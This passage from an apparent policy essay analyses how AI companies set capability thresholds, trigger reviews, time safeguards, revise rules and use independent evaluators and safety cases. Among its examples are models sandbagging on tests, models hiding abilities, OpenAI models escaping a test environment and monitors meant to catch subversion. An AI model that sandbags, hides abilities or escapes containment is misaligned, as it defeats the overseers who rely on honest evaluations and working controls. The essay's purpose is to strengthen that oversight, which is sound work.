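This rule puts safeguards on some models that don't need them. Critics can also object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model lacks a dangerous capability, so the restrictions become permanent and companies abandon the rule wherever it is expensive. Anthropic's milder response to uncertainty about novel weapons gives this objection some support. The rule works best for cheap safeguards, which make sense even at a 5 percent chance of danger. A company could require a higher probability of danger before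 an expensive response, as long as it published that probability.

The rule would have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute of February 2026, since OpenAI had no robust test with which to rule out long-range autonomy.

### Combine triggers that fail for different reasons

Suppose a test misses 30 percent of the models that have crossed a threshold. A company adds a second test with the same miss rate and responds if either test flags a model. Together, the tests miss 9 percent of these models (0.3 × 0.3) if they fail independently, but still about 30 percent if they fail for the same reason.

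Most pairs of tests fall between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between their failures, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.21*r*. In the table, each test is also assumed to raise a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models, with the same correlation *r* between the two tests' false alarms.

| When the company responds | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 30% | 10% |
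| Either of two independent tests does | 9% | 19% |
| Either of two tests does, with a correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Either of two tests does, and they always fail together | 30% | 10% |
| Both of two independent tests do | 51% | 1% |

A company that waits for both tests to agree does worse at catching dangerous models than a company with one test.

This also affects tests that a company runs in sequence. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, starts with low-cost evaluations and a threshold for general capability, followed by "pre-hazard" thresholds and then thresholds for hazardous capabilities. A sequence saves money because weak models never reach the expensive tests. But if a model must fail the first check before anyone runs the second, two checks that each miss 30 percent will together miss 51 percent. The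 first check therefore has to be very sensitive. If it misses only 2 percent, the sequence misses about 31 percent.

If one biology quiz underestimates a model, a second quiz probably will too, because weak prompting lowers both scores and a model that sandbags on one may sandbag on the other. A quiz works better alongside a different kind of evidence, such as perplexity, a trial with novices, or records of what customers do with the model.

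Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows the benefit of having more than one criterion. The company met the threshold in November 2026 through the pace of progress, but would not have met one based only on replacing its staff.

This also causes more false alarms. A harder problem is that designers have to guess the correlation, because they have seen only a few confirmed crossings. Testers could get some evidence by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then checking which tests still find it, though a model that hid an ability without being trained to might do it differently.

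### Add triggers that name no capability

A capability test can find only what somebody thought to look for. An incident, a failed prediction or a scheduled date can trigger a review even if nobody has identified the danger.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. A written incident trigger would have required that pause and let outsiders check that it happened.

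OpenAI has since automated some of its responses. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September, a training run pauses if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, as the Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

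The September rule might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Staff responded to the warning on 27 June but decided the evaluation could continue. A better trigger would stop the work until someone showed that the alert was false. OpenAI adopted something close to this in August, with a 30-minute limit.

An incident can also be evidence about a capability threshold. Four days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for an incident, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that experts thought the models might have reached the category that required a pause. OpenAI first placed a model in that category in September.

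Staff who know that an incident report will stop their project may not report. Developers may also avoid tests in which a model could misbehave. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises the same worry about any system that blocks models judged dangerous. A short automatic pause, with protection for the person who reported the problem, would reduce the temptation. It wouldn't help with a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe, because incident triggers rely on small failures coming before large ones.

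Companies can use predictions to get a warning before anything goes wrong. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare. Before training a model, a company could write down a range for each of 20 test scores, with a 90 percent chance that each range contains the result. On average, two scores should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges were sound and the errors independent, five or more would do so only about 4 percent of the time, so five or more surprises could trigger a review of the whole list of dangers.

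The errors would not be independent, since one improvement in training can raise many scores at once, so the chance of five surprises would be higher than 4 percent. The larger weakness is that forecasters who want to avoid a review can write very wide ranges, so someone would have to grade them on precision as well as accuracy.

Scheduled reviews don't need an incident or a forecast to trigger them. According to an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' frameworks, developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. In each of its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also consider whether its decisions to use new models internally since the last report still seem reasonable given what it has learned. This can catch a slowly developing problem that no single test revealed, although a lot can happen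 in the three to six months between reports.

### Write the response and its lead time before the crossing

Planners who protect cities from rising seas face a similar problem, because they don't know how fast the water will rise and a barrier takes decades to build. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a method for this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure, such as a dike of a certain height, will no longer be enough, and then map which measures could follow it. They also choose signposts to monitor and triggers, the values at which to start the next measure.

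The trigger has to come before the limit. Suppose a city's flood barrier can cope with a sea-level rise of 100 centimetres, and a new one takes 30 years to build. The city has to start building the replacement at 70 centimetres if the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, and at 40 if it rises 2 centimetres a year.

Effective compute is the AI equivalent of the water level, and it grows exponentially. If it grows *g*-fold a year and the response takes *L* years, the trigger has to be set at the dangerous level divided by *g*ᴸ.

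| Lead time of the response | Margin at 9-fold growth a year | Margin at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Two years | 81-fold | 6,561-fold |

A capability threshold can trigger isolation and monitoring in time because they take only weeks to set up. But if security against the most capable states takes even two years to build and models improve 81-fold a year, the threshold for starting that work would have to apply to models that nobody considers dangerous. A company that will need such security therefore has to start building it without waiting for a test result.

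Karnofsky's 2024 sketch used a related criterion, which treated an ability as a good candidate for a threshold if it would call for safeguards that were hard to put in place. A company has much less need to commit in advance to safeguards it can add quickly.

OpenAI broke this rule with Astra. It was still rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If it had attached a lead time to each Critical safeguard, it would have seen that most of the work had to begin by February, when a model reached High.

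Planning early wastes effort if the danger never arrives or takes another form. Anthropic raises a stronger objection, which is that it found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make. The company has a point about technical details, since a filter designed in 2023 would be a poor defence today. But it can still write down in advance which work stops, who stops it, what the safeguards must achieve and how long they will take, because these go out of date more slowly than a filter's design.

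The comparison with flood planning has limits. Tide gauges measure what planners care about, and the sea doesn't behave differently when it's being watched. A city that builds its barrier early doesn't lose business to a city that waits. Flood planners also know most of their options, whereas nobody has a proven safeguard for some of the abilities on the AI companies' lists.

### Fix who may revise a threshold, on what evidence and with what delay

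Clinical trials show one way to set a rule before seeing the results it will apply to. Before a trial starts, its designers write down how often they will look at the data and how strong the evidence must be for them to stop. Extra looks increase the chance of a mistake. If a drug has no effect but researchers check for one five times as data come in, using the usual 5 percent standard each time, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding an effect that isn't there.

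Clinical trial designers compensate for repeated looks at the data by demanding much stronger evidence early on. In the common O'Brien-Fleming design with five looks, the p-value must be below about 0.00001 at the first look and about 0.04 at the last. Researchers can change the protocol later, but those making the change normally don't know which treatment is ahead.

AI companies can't easily copy that last safeguard, because the people who understand a threshold well enough to rewrite it usually know how the next model is performing. A delay can partly replace it. If looser wording takes effect only after 90 days, a company can't use it to clear a model that is about to come out. The company should also have to cite evidence about the danger that it didn't have when it wrote the old text. Stricter wording could take effect at once, since a company has little reason to abuse it.

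Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. These rules establish who may revise the thresholds, but they set no standard of evidence for revisions and don't require advance notice to outsiders.

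With a 90-day delay, Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old wording of its threshold for novel weapons. It could still have argued publicly for the new definition, and readers could have compared the verdicts under both.

The delay does harm when the old rule is wrong. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute roughly triples in 90 days, so a company might follow a bad definition for a whole generation of models. A public waiver that expires after a few weeks would cover urgent cases. The more basic weakness is that a company can delete the notice period as easily as it can change the threshold, and only a law or a contract can prevent this. Still, outsiders would recognise the deletion of a notice period as a retreat much more easily than they could interpret a reworded footnote.

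### Give the verdict to someone without a stake in it

An independent committee usually reviews the results of a large clinical trial and recommends whether to stop it, so the company paying for the trial doesn't decide alone. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, ended a trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women about three years early because breast cancers had passed the limit set in advance and an index combining several diseases also showed more harm than benefit. The designers had required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

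That committee could compare the number of cancers in women who took the hormones with the number in women who did not. People judging a capability threshold have to infer danger from test scores, usually without a comparison group. The treatment also stays the same during a trial, whereas a developer keeps changing its model. An outside judge of AI would therefore make decisions that are more open to dispute than a medical committee's. This makes independence more important, but it also makes the judge's mistakes harder to spot.

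AI companies still keep these decisions largely to themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists the reviewing bodies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and all of them are internal to the companies. Giving several people a veto is better than relying on one decision-maker, as *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposed in response to OpenAI's first framework. It pointed out that engineers could advise against the *Challenger* shuttle launch but could not veto it. The September 2026 guidelines give a veto to each of the senior leaders who review a training run, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. But these leaders work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, so they may well all make the same mistake.

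The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives an example of this pressure. Two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. A judge with no release date to meet might have decided differently, if the warning had reached them.

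An employee's concern might not reach an outside assessor even now. In November 2026 OpenAI let in four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher as saying that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

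The assessors have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. None of the published terms gives an assessor a vote on whether a model has reached a threshold.

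Anthropic sets stricter conditions for reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. But it has to commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model above the AI research threshold and omits so much that readers can't assess its conclusions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, and the review doesn't bind them.

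Independent evaluation is slow and requires access to confidential information. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its public warning, while Apollo Research's project will take four months. Testing only the finished model would be faster but would miss too much. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

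It is also hard to find assessors who have enough expertise and no stake in the result. They may want future contracts or jobs from developers, who can afford to hire them or buy their employers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

If evaluators published their methods and findings, outside scientists could form their own view and judge the evaluators' work. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). When an evaluator publishes only a general verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job or went easy on the company. Even with full publication, outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator tested the right system. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) notes that they can't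 confirm this at present. Makers of operating systems can partly solve this problem by giving each component a digital fingerprint that others can check.

### Whether safety cases can replace thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A company using a capability threshold acts when a model can do something dangerous, but a safety case requires the company to argue that the system is safe even if nobody has found a dangerous ability.

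OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would require a written safety argument for every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The argument has to cover the model's alignment training, the environment that contains it and the monitoring of its behavior. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all the affected runs. This last provision is the best protection against surprise in any of the companies' documents, because a discovery can stop the work even if it matches no threshold.

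OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached this standard. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic made a similar change when it stopped defining future safety levels and recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. It explained that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. But the change also weakened its own commitment, since, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic had promised an affirmative case at the AI R&D-4 level, and version 3.0 turned this into a recommendation to the industry.

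Both approaches still rely on named capabilities. Anthropic uses a list of them to decide when an argument is due. It also expects that an early argument about sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", that is, on the model being unable to do it. That still requires a capability level and a test. OpenAI can start the process without a named capability, but an argument that a test environment will hold depends on how good the model is at breaking out. In both cases, the threshold becomes a premise of the argument.

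Choosing the premise late lets the author fit it to one model in one setting, but by then the company already has a model it wants to train or release. A threshold written a year earlier at least gives outsiders something to compare the premise with.

Another weakness of long arguments is that a reader can find every step convincing and still be too confident in the conclusion. Apollo Research is examining four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If a safety case needed all four claims to be true, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81 percent.

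The main difficulty therefore falls on whoever judges the argument. Westover doubts that anyone yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Judges would have to decide without clear principles while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on as before with the judges' approval. Cotra has a similar concern about the evidence, because companies' current claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

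For now, Westover would prefer rules that need less judgement, such as a six-month wait before developers can use a new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing power they use for that research. Such rules would also slow harmless work, but a company couldn't avoid them with a persuasive document. He also objects that a system which only blocks dangerous deployments would act too late and not address the theft of a company's methods. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection about timing, since they apply during training.

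Judging a safety case also requires people inside the company who will challenge it, and a dissent report is worth little if its author fears losing their job over it. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives only one side of a disputed dismissal.

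Thresholds and safety cases work better together. A threshold set in advance can determine when a developer's safety case has to meet a higher standard and when someone outside the company has to accept it. The developer can then argue for whatever safeguards suit the model, instead of having to predict them years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to write safety cases and have invited outsiders to comment, but neither has given an outsider the power to reject one.
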